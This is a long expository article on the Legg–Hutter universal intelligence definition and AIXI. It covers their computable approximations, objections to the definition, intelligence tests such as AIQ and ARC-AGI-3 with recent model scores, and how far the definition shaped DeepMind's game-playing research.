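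The guarantees require the true universe to be among the agent's hypotheses, a condition called a grain of truth. This is hard to satisfy when the universe contains the agent, because the agent's behaviour depends on its hypotheses, which must in turn include that behaviour. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy the condition with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the likely output of programs, including programs that use the device. It avoids contradictions by answering some questions at random. Agents that use it can form consistent predictions of one another. This makes the theory coherent, but the agents can't be run on an ordinary computer, which has no such oracle.

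### The Monte-Carlo agent

Veness and colleagues built what they called the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. They replaced each half of the equation with something cheaper.

The agent plans with Monte-Carlo tree search, a technique also used by programs that play Go. It samples possible futures instead of going through all of them, and takes more samples of the actions that look promising. It learns by mixing a large family of predictors, with more weight on the simpler ones. Each predicts the next bit of experience from a limited number of preceding bits. This keeps AIXI's preference for simplicity but leaves out most of AIXI's hypotheses, including any in which the next bit depends directly on something from long ago.

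The team tested the agent on nine small games without telling it the rules. The games included two mazes, a grid, noughts and crosses against an opponent who moves at random, rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with a predictable habit, a poker game with three cards, and a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only its immediate surroundings.

Two more were variants of a game called Tiger, in which a tiger waits behind one door and a pot of gold behind the other. Opening the door to the gold gives a reward of 10, opening the door to the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening identifies the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. A player who opens the safer-looking door after listening once loses 6.5 on average, but after two reports that agree, the same choice gains about 6.7. A good player therefore has to listen more than once before opening a door, as AIXI would.

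In each test the agent first learned while taking many random actions. The team then measured its average reward over 5,000 cycles with no random actions. The agent matched or beat two earlier general learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game. The comparison with U-Tree is somewhat weak because no public version existed and the team wrote its own, although they tuned it for each game.

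These were modest achievements for a general agent. For each move, the agent sampled 500 futures and looked between 2 and 12 cycles ahead. Its memory in Pac-Man was 96 bits, which covers fewer than four moves. Its random actions were a larger departure from the theory. AIXI explores on its own because it plans far enough ahead to benefit from the information it gains. The Monte-Carlo agent could not plan that far, so the team had to force it to explore by making it move at random, at least 90% of the time at the start of training.

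*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extended the method to let a designer give the agent background knowledge as logical statements. But Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

### Doing without the search

Later variants of AIXI drop the search through future actions. Catt and colleagues proposed the first, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It learns a model of its environment and a model of its own behaviour. For each action, it estimates the reward that would follow if it took that action and then behaved as usual, and it takes the action with the highest estimate. Meulemans and colleagues adopted this self-prediction for their embedded agents.

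When deciding whether to buy a gym membership, AIXI would work out the best training plan and assume it will follow that plan, whereas Self-AIXI would judge the membership by how often it actually goes to the gym. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that humans arguably plan like Self-AIXI, since they make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

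According to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), Self-AIXI eventually earns as much as AIXI under suitable assumptions. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, object that some of the assumptions in the original proof were unjustified. They give a new proof for a version of Self-AIXI that occasionally takes a random action. The new proof shows only that this version ends up close to the best possible performance, and how close depends on how often it acts at random.

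Kim and Lee's own agent, AIQI, also drops the model of the environment. Instead, it uses its history to predict how much reward will follow each available action over a set number of cycles. It mixes many such predictors, weights them by how well they have predicted so far, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Most practical reinforcement learning is also "model-free", but all the established optimal agents in this branch of theory before AIQI relied on a model of the environment.

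Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin above zero, AIQI can be adjusted to eventually stay within that margin of the best reward available to it. Agents that never act at random, including AIXI, cannot guarantee this for margins below 1/4 when rewards range from 0 to 1. The proof for AIQI assumes a grain of truth, which a reflective oracle can again supply.

AIXI still scores highest despite AIQI's guarantee. The guarantee applies only in the long run, with no limit on how long AIQI may take to learn, while the universal intelligence score counts reward from the first cycle. The guarantee also compares AIQI with the best that is possible from its current position, so AIQI would still satisfy it after falling into a trap.

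AIQI is worse than AIXI at learning from a record of another player's actions. Kim and Lee describe a task that gives a reward of 1 to an agent that presses the first button at every step. An agent that starts with that button but later presses another gets nothing, and one that starts with any other button gets a small, certain reward, say 0.3. If the record comes from a clumsy player who starts correctly but completes the sequence only 15% of the time, AIQI will conclude that the first button is worth 0.15 and avoid it. AIXI can work out that it could complete the sequence itself.

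Kim and Lee also tested a computable version of AIQI against the Monte-Carlo agent on rock-paper-scissors, three-card poker and the grid. AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time, since it doesn't search before each move. In the grid, they had cut the Monte-Carlo agent's search to 40 sampled futures per move to keep running times manageable. They note that the agent can play optimally there with orders of magnitude more computation.

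## Is it a sound definition, and can it be measured?

AIXI has the highest universal intelligence score only if AIXI and the score use the same reference machine, the universal computer that determines the length of every program. The formula does not specify which machine to use, and a different choice can reverse the ranking of two agents.

### One ranking for each machine

With the invented complexities of the worked example, the generalist scored about 21 times as high as the chess specialist. Suppose an engineer designs a new machine that runs chess whenever it reads a certain two-bit code. It can also run any program written for the old machine, but each one needs an 18-bit prefix. The new machine is still universal, but on it chess is very simple and the two small games are complicated.

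| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation | 4 bits | 22 bits |
| Slide | 6 bits | 24 bits |
| Chess | 20 bits | 2 bits |
| **Generalist's score** | **about 0.021** | **about 0.00000008** |
| **Specialist's score** | **about 0.00098** | **about 0.25** |

The specialist now scores about three million times as much as the generalist, although neither agent plays any differently. Changing the reference machine can change which of two agents ranks as more intelligent, unlike converting metres to feet, which keeps heights in the same order.

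This is consistent with the rule that a new machine changes complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, which here is 18. An 18-bit change matters little for prediction. Solomonoff's bound on the total error is about 0.35 times the complexity of the true process, so the new machine raises the bound by about 6 over an infinite sequence, and the data eventually correct a bad start. In the intelligence score, however, an 18-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by 262,144, and the weights stay the same whatever the agent observes.

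Leike and Hutter proved that any policy a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, can come as close as one likes to the highest possible score under some choice of weights. Conversely, an AIXI built on a badly chosen machine can come as close as one likes to the lowest score on an ordinary scale.

Their proof uses an environment that punishes any departure from a chosen policy. As long as the agent follows the policy, the environment behaves exactly like the usual mixture of all environments. After the first departure, it never gives any reward again. If this environment has 99% of the weight, departing from the policy can be worth at most about 0.01, so AIXI will follow the policy whenever it expects more than that from doing so. Experience can't change this, because an agent that follows the policy sees just what it would see if departures weren't punished. Leike and Hutter call this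 a dogmatic prior. For example, in a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, the enforced policy might get only every third bit right. AIXI would keep following it and do worse than random guessing.

The score can also depend almost entirely on a single guess. An environment might give full reward forever after one particular first action and no reward after any other. If that environment has 99.9% of the weight, a deterministic agent scores above 0.999 if its first action is right and below 0.001 if it is wrong, whatever it does later.

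If the agent has a finite lifetime, a suitable machine can give every agent the same score. Each program on this machine starts with a string of bits, one for each cycle of the agent's life, that scrambles the agent's actions before they reach the environment. Averaged over all possible strings, the agent's choices have no effect. This result is less worrying than the others because it needs a machine whose shortest program has more bits than the agent has cycles to live, and it fails if the agent lives longer.

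Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, and the obvious reply is that nobody would choose them. But no one has a satisfactory account of what a natural machine is. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find one by imagining universal machines that simulate one another at random, with short translation programs more likely than long ones. He looked for the share of the time that each machine would come up in the long run, but found that no stable set of shares exists.

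Another idea is to accept only machines that can simulate an ordinary machine with a short added program, and that an ordinary machine can simulate the same way. This rule still admits some dogmatic machines. One that holds AIXI to a given policy unless expected reward falls below a thousandth needs only ten extra bits to run ordinary programs. For an ordinary machine to simulate the dogmatic one, it needs a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and the threshold, which is short if the policy is to do nothing. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out that the rule "just pushes the choice" to whichever machine counts as ordinary.

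Legg and Veness gave an earlier defence in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They argued that very powerful agents such as AIXI will score well on any reference machine if they can first practise on sample environments and so learn which ones the measure weights most heavily. Leike and Hutter's proofs do not refute this, because they allow no practice. But practice only helps an agent adapt to a given machine, without showing which machine to use. Legg and Veness accepted that this choice is important for more limited agents, which include every agent anyone can build, and they credited Bill Hibbard with showing in 2009 that it can cause serious problems in the worst case. They hoped that ordinary learning programs on a fairly natural machine would avoid that worst case, which can be tested.

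### No free lunch

A second objection holds that no agent can be better than others in general. It rests on the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for search problems in 1997. The theorems show that all methods do equally well on average when every possible problem counts equally, so an agent that gains on some problems must lose as much on others.

To illustrate, suppose two players try to predict three coin tosses, one at a time. The first player guesses heads and then repeats whatever came up last, while the second always guesses the opposite of the first player's guess. If all eight possible sequences count equally, both players average 1.5 correct guesses, so learning from the past gives the first player no advantage. If instead three heads and three tails have a weight of 1/4 each, and the other six sequences have 1/12 each, the first player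 averages about 1.83 correct guesses and the second about 1.17.

The universal intelligence score resembles the second case. Its weights are very unequal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. This fully answers the claim that a general measure is impossible, but it also means the ranking of agents comes entirely from the decision to favour some environments over others. Tests for people have the same difficulty. Legg and Hutter noted that different cultures emphasise different mental abilities, which may make a truly objective comparison of scores impossible, and that the weighting problem would return in their own definition.

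### Is a simple world more likely?

Legg and Hutter justified their weights by Occam's razor. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski reject that justification in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They welcome the idea of judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments, but they know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the true ones. They argue that "simplicity" is a vague word that people interpret very differently, as superintelligent machines might too. They add that simple and complex things exist side by side throughout nature and society, with particles combining to form galaxies and individuals to form nations.

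The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. The objection then becomes the earlier problem of how to choose that machine. The example of galaxies is also weaker than it looks, because complexity in this sense is the length of the program, and a short program can produce something very intricate. But an agent deals with a particular kitchen or stock market rather than the laws of physics in general, and a program needs many more bits to pick out that one place from everything else the laws could produce.

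Dominitz and Manski do accept a different argument for simplicity, from machine learning theory, that does not depend on the truth being simple. A preference for simple rules can help a program generalise beyond its training data. This may be a reason for an agent to use the razor, but not for an examiner to fill the test with simple worlds.

They also criticise scientists who use the razor to pick a single hypothesis when several fit the evidence. That does not apply to Legg and Hutter, whose method keeps every hypothesis and weights each one. Another of their complaints does apply to Legg and Hutter, namely that analysts spread precise probabilities over a range of assumptions with little credible basis for choosing them.

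They instead start from decision theory without such probabilities. A decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and first rules out any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Nearly everyone accepts this step. Choosing among the remaining actions is harder, and they think there are reasonable ways to do it but no single best one.

The first step removes nothing when applied to whole agents, since Leike and Hutter showed that across all computable environments no agent beats another in this way. The two best-known rules for the second step don't help either. One judges each agent by its worst environment, but some environment gives every agent zero reward, so all agents score zero. The other judges each agent by its largest shortfall from the best possible result. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards only a course of action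 the agent is very unlikely to take, so every agent's largest shortfall is at or arbitrarily close to the maximum. Dominitz and Manski are right that Legg and Hutter's weights lack a strong justification, but ranking agents requires either weighting the environments somehow or considering fewer of them.

### A table of AIXI's moves

Legg and Hutter accepted that a lookup table like Ned Block's would deserve a high score if it did well across a wide range of environments. Leike and Hutter later proved that such tables exist. Their table lists what AIXI would do after every possible history up to a fixed number of cycles, then repeats an arbitrary action. A long enough table scores arbitrarily close to AIXI.

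They proved this for agents that discount future reward. With a discount factor of 0.95, rewards after the first 90 cycles count for less than 1% of the total, so a table of moves for those 90 cycles would be enough to come within 0.01 of AIXI's score. Legg and Hutter's formula has no discounting, but a long enough table also works there, because the cap on total reward leaves less and less to earn in later cycles.

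No one could build this table. If the agent can receive 16 different combinations of observation and reward in each cycle, 90 cycles require more than $10^{107}$ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No program could fill in the entries either, because AIXI is uncomputable. The result still confirms Block's point of principle, because a device that learns nothing could get almost the highest possible score, but it doesn't offer a practical way to cheat.

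Defenders of the definition can reasonably reply that the table contains AIXI's choices, so whatever found those choices did the intelligent work. But the formula has no term for work done before the test begins.

### Efficiency instead of performance

That missing term is central to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Chollet, an AI researcher, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, since a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it needed and how far the new tasks differ from the old ones. By this definition, a program that reaches a given standard at chess after a hundred games is more intelligent than one that needs ten million.

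Universal intelligence is closer to Chollet's definition than it may seem, since slow learners miss rewards and so score lower. The two differ mainly over knowledge and training acquired before the first cycle of interaction. Under the 2007 definition, an agent can start with any amount of either without lowering its score, whereas Chollet counts both against it.

Chollet also limited the tasks to those that matter to people. He took the no-free-lunch theorems to show that intelligence is always relative to some range of problems, and human intelligence is the only kind of general intelligence we know well enough to use as a guide. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives a practical reason for a similar limit. Some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with much knowledge about it. AIXI starts with no such knowledge, so no passenger would want it to drive the car.

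Legg and Hutter's framework could accommodate part of this. Legg and Veness considered a complex reference machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. Each challenge would then have a weight similar to its likelihood in reality. The formula would favour agents suited to our surroundings, but it would also be much less independent of them.

Chollet's proposal does not allow comparisons between people and flies, or between people and a machine that operates in a very different environment, which were a large part of what Legg and Hutter wanted. It also requires measures of prior knowledge, experience and difficulty. Chollet defined these in terms of program length, so his formula is no easier to calculate exactly than theirs. But his proposal is often better for choosing between two machine-learning systems, because developers can tell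 a good deal about how much training each system received.

### Turning the sum into a sample

Legg and Veness built a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), that replaces the infinite sum in the formula with a random sample. The test generates random bits until they form a complete program, runs the program as an environment, lets the agent interact with it and records the reward. The agent's AIQ is its average reward over many repetitions.

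This avoids calculating complexity. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs come up more often without any explicit weighting. The C-test, an older test that José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague published in 1998, did calculate complexities. Finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than 2 trillion others.

Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language with eight commands, as their reference machine. The commands move along a tape, raise or lower the number in the current cell, read, write and loop. Legg and Veness added a ninth that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. In each cycle the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. The test discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, because there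 is no general way to tell whether a long-running program will ever finish. About 90% of programs stay within the limit.

They also dropped the cap on total reward, because one can't know in advance whether a random program will stay within it. They avoided discounting as well, since it gives the least weight to the later cycles, when the agent has probably learned the most. Each trial has a fixed length and every cycle counts equally, so a lucky first move matters far less than in the alternation game.

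Legg and Veness also made a small but important change. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of all its rewards, and they ran every program both ways. An agent that acts at random therefore has an AIQ of zero. So does any agent that ignores its rewards, because whatever it gains in one version it loses in the other. The timer that flips a switch would score zero, and so would a chess program that plays to win even when winning is punished. Under the 2007 formula, both could earn credit for habits that happened to be rewarded.

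Legg and Veness tested six kinds of agent:

1. Random, which ignores everything.
2. Freq, which records the average reward for each action, ignores observations, and usually takes the best action.
3. Q(0), a standard program that learns a table of how much reward to expect from each action in each situation.
4. Q(λ), a version that also gives credit to earlier actions that led up to a reward.
5. HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
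6. The Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI.

In trials of 100,000 cycles, their AIQs increased in this order. In shorter trials, all the learning agents did worse and the Monte-Carlo agent no longer scored highest, apparently because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Searching more before each move consistently raised its score. A longer memory seemed to stop helping at a depth of about 8, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure. The team ran 10,000 samples in each test for every agent except the Monte-Carlo one, which needed far more computing time.

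The rankings also stayed broadly the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on the tape from 2 to 20, swapped the positions of reward and observation, and allowed more computation per cycle. However, these are small changes to one machine, and Leike and Hutter's examples involve much larger ones. The best evidence against the worst case is that Legg and Veness did not select BF for its favorable results, since it was the first and only reference machine they tried.

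It is harder to say whether AIQ measures intelligence. The main evidence is that agents the researchers already expected to be more intelligent scored higher. Legg and Hutter had discussed the same difficulty with testing animals. A children's IQ test is supported by its ability to predict success at school, but it is unclear what an animal's score should predict. They noted that if the answer were number of offspring, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. AIQ has no equivalent of school results to predict, and Legg and Veness acknowledged that no experiment can prove a test of intelligence correct.

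The environments were also strange. Among those the researchers examined, programs of fewer than 5 symbols produced nothing very interesting, while many with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. Few in between resembled anything people or animals use their intelligence for.

### When people took the test

Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had meanwhile designed a test intended for any subject, which they described in *Measuring Universal Intelligence* (2010). An examiner can stop this "anytime" test at any moment and still get an estimate, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test starts with simple environments and adapts their complexity and speed to the subject's performance, so it could in principle assess both a slow animal and a fast computer. Legg and Veness borrowed some of its ideas, including zero as the natural score for random behaviour.

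Unlike the 2007 formula, this design accounts for time, because an examiner can't wait indefinitely for each answer.

Javier Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo, Dowe and colleagues then used a simplified version to test human subjects in 2011. Each environment had 3, 6 or 9 states with random connections between them. Rewards and punishments moved around these states along a fixed random path, and the subject had to learn where to go. To estimate each environment's complexity, the team compressed a description of it with the file-compression program gzip and measured the size of the result.

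The human subjects did no better than Q-learning, the table-based method that came third from the bottom in Legg and Veness's ranking. Q-learning can't hold a conversation or plan a journey, so a test on which it equals people is missing something important. Legg and Veness suspected that people did poorly because the environments' simple random patterns suit algorithms better. They also pointed out that the team had drawn its environments from a small fixed family instead of from all programs, so the result is not direct evidence about universal intelligence.

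Random programs rarely contain faces, tools or conversations, so humans may score low on a test that samples from all programs. A low score could mean that human intelligence is narrower than we like to think, or that the test covers the wrong environments. Most later work has taken the second view.

### The measures researchers use now

Legg has since helped to produce a standard based much more on human performance. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind, rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. An "Emerging" system, the lowest level of AI, is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person,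 and the team classed the ChatGPT of the time as an Emerging general system.

This scheme retains two ideas from 2007, that intelligence requires breadth and that systems should be judged by what they can do, whatever goes on inside them. It leaves out the reward signal, the weights and the environments that have nothing to do with people. Its scale is also relative, like the IQ scores that Legg and Hutter wanted to get away from, and everything above the best human falls into a single category. The paper describes levels but doesn't supply a set of tasks to measure them, so applying the scheme in practice requires other tests.

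Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework moves further from the original idea. It divides general ability into ten cognitive faculties, including learning, memory and reasoning, which Legg and Hutter had left out of their definition. A profile of ten results is more informative than one number when a system is excellent at some things and poor at others. It also avoids having to decide how much weight to give memory relative to reasoning. However, it gives no overall ranking, and it might miss some strengths of an unfamiliar kind of mind.

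ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, is in some ways the closest of the three to the 2007 definition. It comes from ARC Prize, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, and continues a series of puzzles that began with his 2019 paper. In the first two sets, the test-taker sees examples of a pattern and has to apply it to a new case. They were designed to be easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private evaluation tasks in the first set scored 97% and 98%. In the second set, between 2 and 10 people attempted each task, and at least two untrained members of the public solved it.

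The third set consists of small video games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player has to explore, work out the goal, build a model of how the game behaves and plan a way to win. The player's score also depends on how many actions it uses compared with people. The games require only basic knowledge of things such as objects, and people can solve all of them.

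An agent in the 2007 paper is in the same situation. It faces an unfamiliar environment, nobody tells it the goal, and it has to learn by acting. Legg and Veness had criticised the C-test because it only asked subjects to continue sequences and so never tested exploration. Recent results support the distinction between continuing a pattern and exploring. In ARC Prize's *Results*, Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scores 81.7% on the second set of puzzles and 2.55% on the interactive games.

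ARC-AGI-3 is not meant to be a universal measure. People designed its games for people, without trying to cover all computable environments or weight them by simplicity. The comparison with humans also includes part of Chollet's idea of efficiency, but it counts only actions within the game, not the data or training a model received beforehand.

Scores have risen extremely fast. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at launch. Later figures depend heavily on the "harness", the software that connects a model to the games and determines what information it can retain between moves. ARC Prize's Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so the model can reuse its work.

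| Model | Date in 2026 | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | Official harness of the time | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | Official harness of the time | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | Not listed | 97.46% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Not listed | 97.72% |
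| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | Not listed | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | Not listed | 100.00% |

The October and November figures come from ARC Prize's general results table, which doesn't list the harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses one of the two harnesses for every result on these games, but the general table doesn't show which, so the October and November scores can't safely be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

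The dispute over harnesses began in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense old material. The official harness discarded the reasoning after each action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize answered that fair comparisons require a standard set-up without company-specific settings. Both positions are reasonable, because OpenAI was measuring a model with the tools its customers would use, while ARC Prize was trying to measure the model alone.

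The 2007 definition would settle the dispute by treating GPT-6 Astra with two different harnesses as two agents, each with its own score. It defines an agent by its policy, and the harness affects which actions the system chooses. But it doesn't help determine how much of the 37-point difference to credit to the model.

The results with either harness show that a system built on a language model can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. It did so by writing the rules of each game in a compact symbolic form and using them to plan.

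It is less certain how far this ability extends. The Decoder noted that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of the games was public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles without seeing the hidden ones. Such training would be legitimate, but it is the kind of prior experience that Chollet wanted to take into account. Opus 5 was well ahead of Claude Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but it was statistically level with Fable 5 and Kimi K3 on Witness, a private collection of interactive puzzle games.

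ARC Prize does not treat a perfect score as proof of AGI. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the organisation points out that its games are closed and deterministic, so the same action in the same position always has the same result. The Tiger game that Veness and colleagues gave their Monte-Carlo agent is not deterministic, because listening at the doors sometimes gives the wrong answer.

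## How far did the definition shape DeepMind?

DeepMind became famous for programs that learned to play many games from little more than the score, much like the definition's agent collecting reward in a range of environments. Legg co-founded the company less than three years after publishing the definition. The resemblance alone is weak evidence that the definition shaped the company's goals, because Legg and Hutter took agents, environments and rewards from reinforcement learning, a field with its own long history, and so did many people at DeepMind who had no particular interest in the formula. Dates, citations and the careers of particular researchers are better evidence.

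### Two founders with different plans

Legg and Hassabis met while both held research posts at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and then a video game designer before he took a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience. Legg had trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies, before studying under Hutter.

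Legg was still lecturing on the theory at this time. The October 2009 listing for one of his talks has seven topics. Five are the nature of intelligence, how to formalise it, Solomonoff induction, AIXI, and the Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI. The other two are whether the brain can teach us anything useful for building an AI, and whether building a superintelligent machine is a good idea. Five months later he devoted a whole seminar to the brain. In the abstract for the Oxford Martin School's *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010), he argued that recent neuroscience offers useful design insights for AGI.

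Both men spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, in August 2010, where Legg presented an early version of the AIQ test. Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010), an audience member's account, describes a test that could run the Monte-Carlo agent on more than 1,000 environments. Legg said he had done much of the work in the previous week.

Hassabis announced a different plan, to build AGI by studying the brain. Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, describes him stalling on stage before he said that he wanted to build AGI. In The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010), he said it would be "crazy to ignore the brain". He wanted to find the algorithms the brain uses and implement them on computers, without copying its neurons. He hoped this would solve, among other problems, how a system gets from what it sees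 to an abstract idea, such as what a city is. The interview contains nothing like the Legg–Hutter definition's sum over computable environments.

Legg also brought contacts to DeepMind. Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, describes Legg as the link to a circle that included Hutter and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI. Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced both men to Peter Thiel, who invested in DeepMind. Legg's thesis had helped make his name in this circle and had won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute. The theory may therefore have helped DeepMind raise money, even if it contributed nothing to the research.

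The founders' stated vision was closer to Hassabis's plan. *From academia to industry* (Legg, 2014), the abstract of a talk about DeepMind's history, describes that vision as combining machine learning and systems neuroscience to create agents with general intelligence. It lists the hired researchers' backgrounds as neuroscience, deep learning, reinforcement learning and Bayesian statistics. The abstract mentions neither the definition nor AIXI, though it is only a paragraph long.

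Legg continued to work on the definition at DeepMind. He was there when he published the 2011 paper on the AIQ test with Veness, who was at the University of Alberta. They argued that without a precise definition of intelligence, researchers could not reliably measure progress towards general AI. A gradual score also shows small improvements better than the Turing test, which a machine either passes or fails. Legg and Veness designed part of the AIQ test for developers deciding whether to accept a new version of an agent. Both versions run on the same sample of programs, so neither wins just because it got easier environments.

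This is the best evidence that Legg saw the definition as a tool for engineers as well as a theory. It doesn't show that DeepMind's engineers used the definition, and the company's best-known results come from other tests.

### One algorithm, 49 games

The first of those tests came from the University of Alberta, a leading centre of reinforcement learning. In 2013 Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf, Veness and Michael Bowling published the Arcade Learning Environment, software that lets programs play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. They tuned their learning programs on five games and tested them on 50 others, to avoid tailoring them to each game.

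Their introduction cites Hutter's 2005 book and Legg's thesis, along with work by Stuart Russell, as theoretical frameworks for general AI. They acknowledge a common aim by citing this work, but their test does not use the formula. In *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, Tom Schaul, Julian Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a closer connection by adapting the universal intelligence score to limited time and drawing the environments from a large space of possible games. Schaul later joined DeepMind, but the company used existing Atari games.

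DeepMind presented its first Atari agent in December 2013. The agent had played only seven games, though Millicosm describes this as the completion of the Atari challenge. Fuller results appeared in *Nature* in 2015 in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, by Volodymyr Mnih, Koray Kavukcuoglu, David Silver and colleagues, including Veness, Legg and Hassabis. The paper cites the 2007 definition to support its statement that a single algorithm able to develop a wide range of skills is a central goal of general AI.

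The agent, called DQN, receives the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and any change in the score. A neural network estimates how much future score each joystick action would lead to, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each action, the agent compares its estimate with the points it received plus its estimate for the new situation, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. This method is Q-learning, which two of Legg and Veness's agents also used, but DQN replaces their table with a neural network. A table would be useless because the agent almost never sees exactly the same screen twice, while a network can treat similar screens alike. The agent also stores its experiences and keeps learning from random samples of them.

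DQN played 49 games with the same design and settings. It beat the best earlier learning programs on 43 of them, and on 29 it reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's score.

DeepMind's Atari agent matches the 2007 scheme quite well in some respects. It wasn't told the rules or the goal of a game and had to learn by trial and error what earned points. The team trained a separate network for each game, which is consistent with Legg and Hutter's formula because the formula also gives the agent a fresh start in every environment. The learning method is what should be assessed, and it was the same for every game.

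DQN's evaluation differed from the Legg–Hutter definition mostly in its scoring. The team counted each game equally, however simple it was, and scored DQN relative to a human tester. They also measured DQN after training, while the universal intelligence score counts reward from the first cycle. The timing made a large difference because DQN trained for about 38 days of playing time per game, while the human tester practised for about two hours.

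DQN also discounted future reward, which Legg and Hutter had refused to do. Its discount factor was 0.99 per decision and it made 15 decisions a second, so a point half a minute away was worth about 1% of a point now. DQN scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to cross a room full of hazards to reach a key before scoring anything. The discount was only part of the problem, because an agent that explores by moving at random almost never reaches the key.

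### From Go to games without rules

Silver, a friend of Hassabis who had worked at his games studio, led the work on Go. He is also an important link to the theory because he co-wrote the paper on the Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI. That agent and DeepMind's Go programs both choose moves with Monte-Carlo tree search, but this doesn't show that AIXI influenced AlphaGo, because the method came from earlier Go programs and the AIXI team had borrowed it from them.

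AlphaGo learned to imitate strong human players from 30 million positions, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero, which followed in 2017, used no human games. It began with random moves and received a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to none.

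AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. For each position, a neural network generates candidate moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses this output to look ahead. The network then trains on the search results, which in turn improves the search. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

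AlphaZero partly answers Legg and Hutter's complaint that Deep Blue could not cope with a change in the rules of chess. In 2020 DeepMind researchers and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik gave it nine variants of chess, and it learned each one from scratch without being redesigned. But people had to supply the new rules and retrain it, whereas Kasparov could have played under new rules immediately. AlphaZero also played only two-player games with no hidden information, and it searched using a perfect simulator of each game, so it didn't have to discover how its environment worked.

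MuZero, which DeepMind described in 2019, removed the need for a simulator by learning its own model from experience and planning with it. The model predicts only what matters for planning (the reward, the likely final result and which moves look good), not the whole next screen or board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, and set new records for the average and median scores across 57 Atari games.

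MuZero is the DeepMind game-playing agent most like AIXI in structure, because it learns how the world responds to its actions, looks ahead and chooses the action with the best expected result. But it learns by adjusting one neural network to improve its predictions, and has nothing like AIXI's universal prior. Its best Atari results took 20 billion frames per game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play, and it still scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

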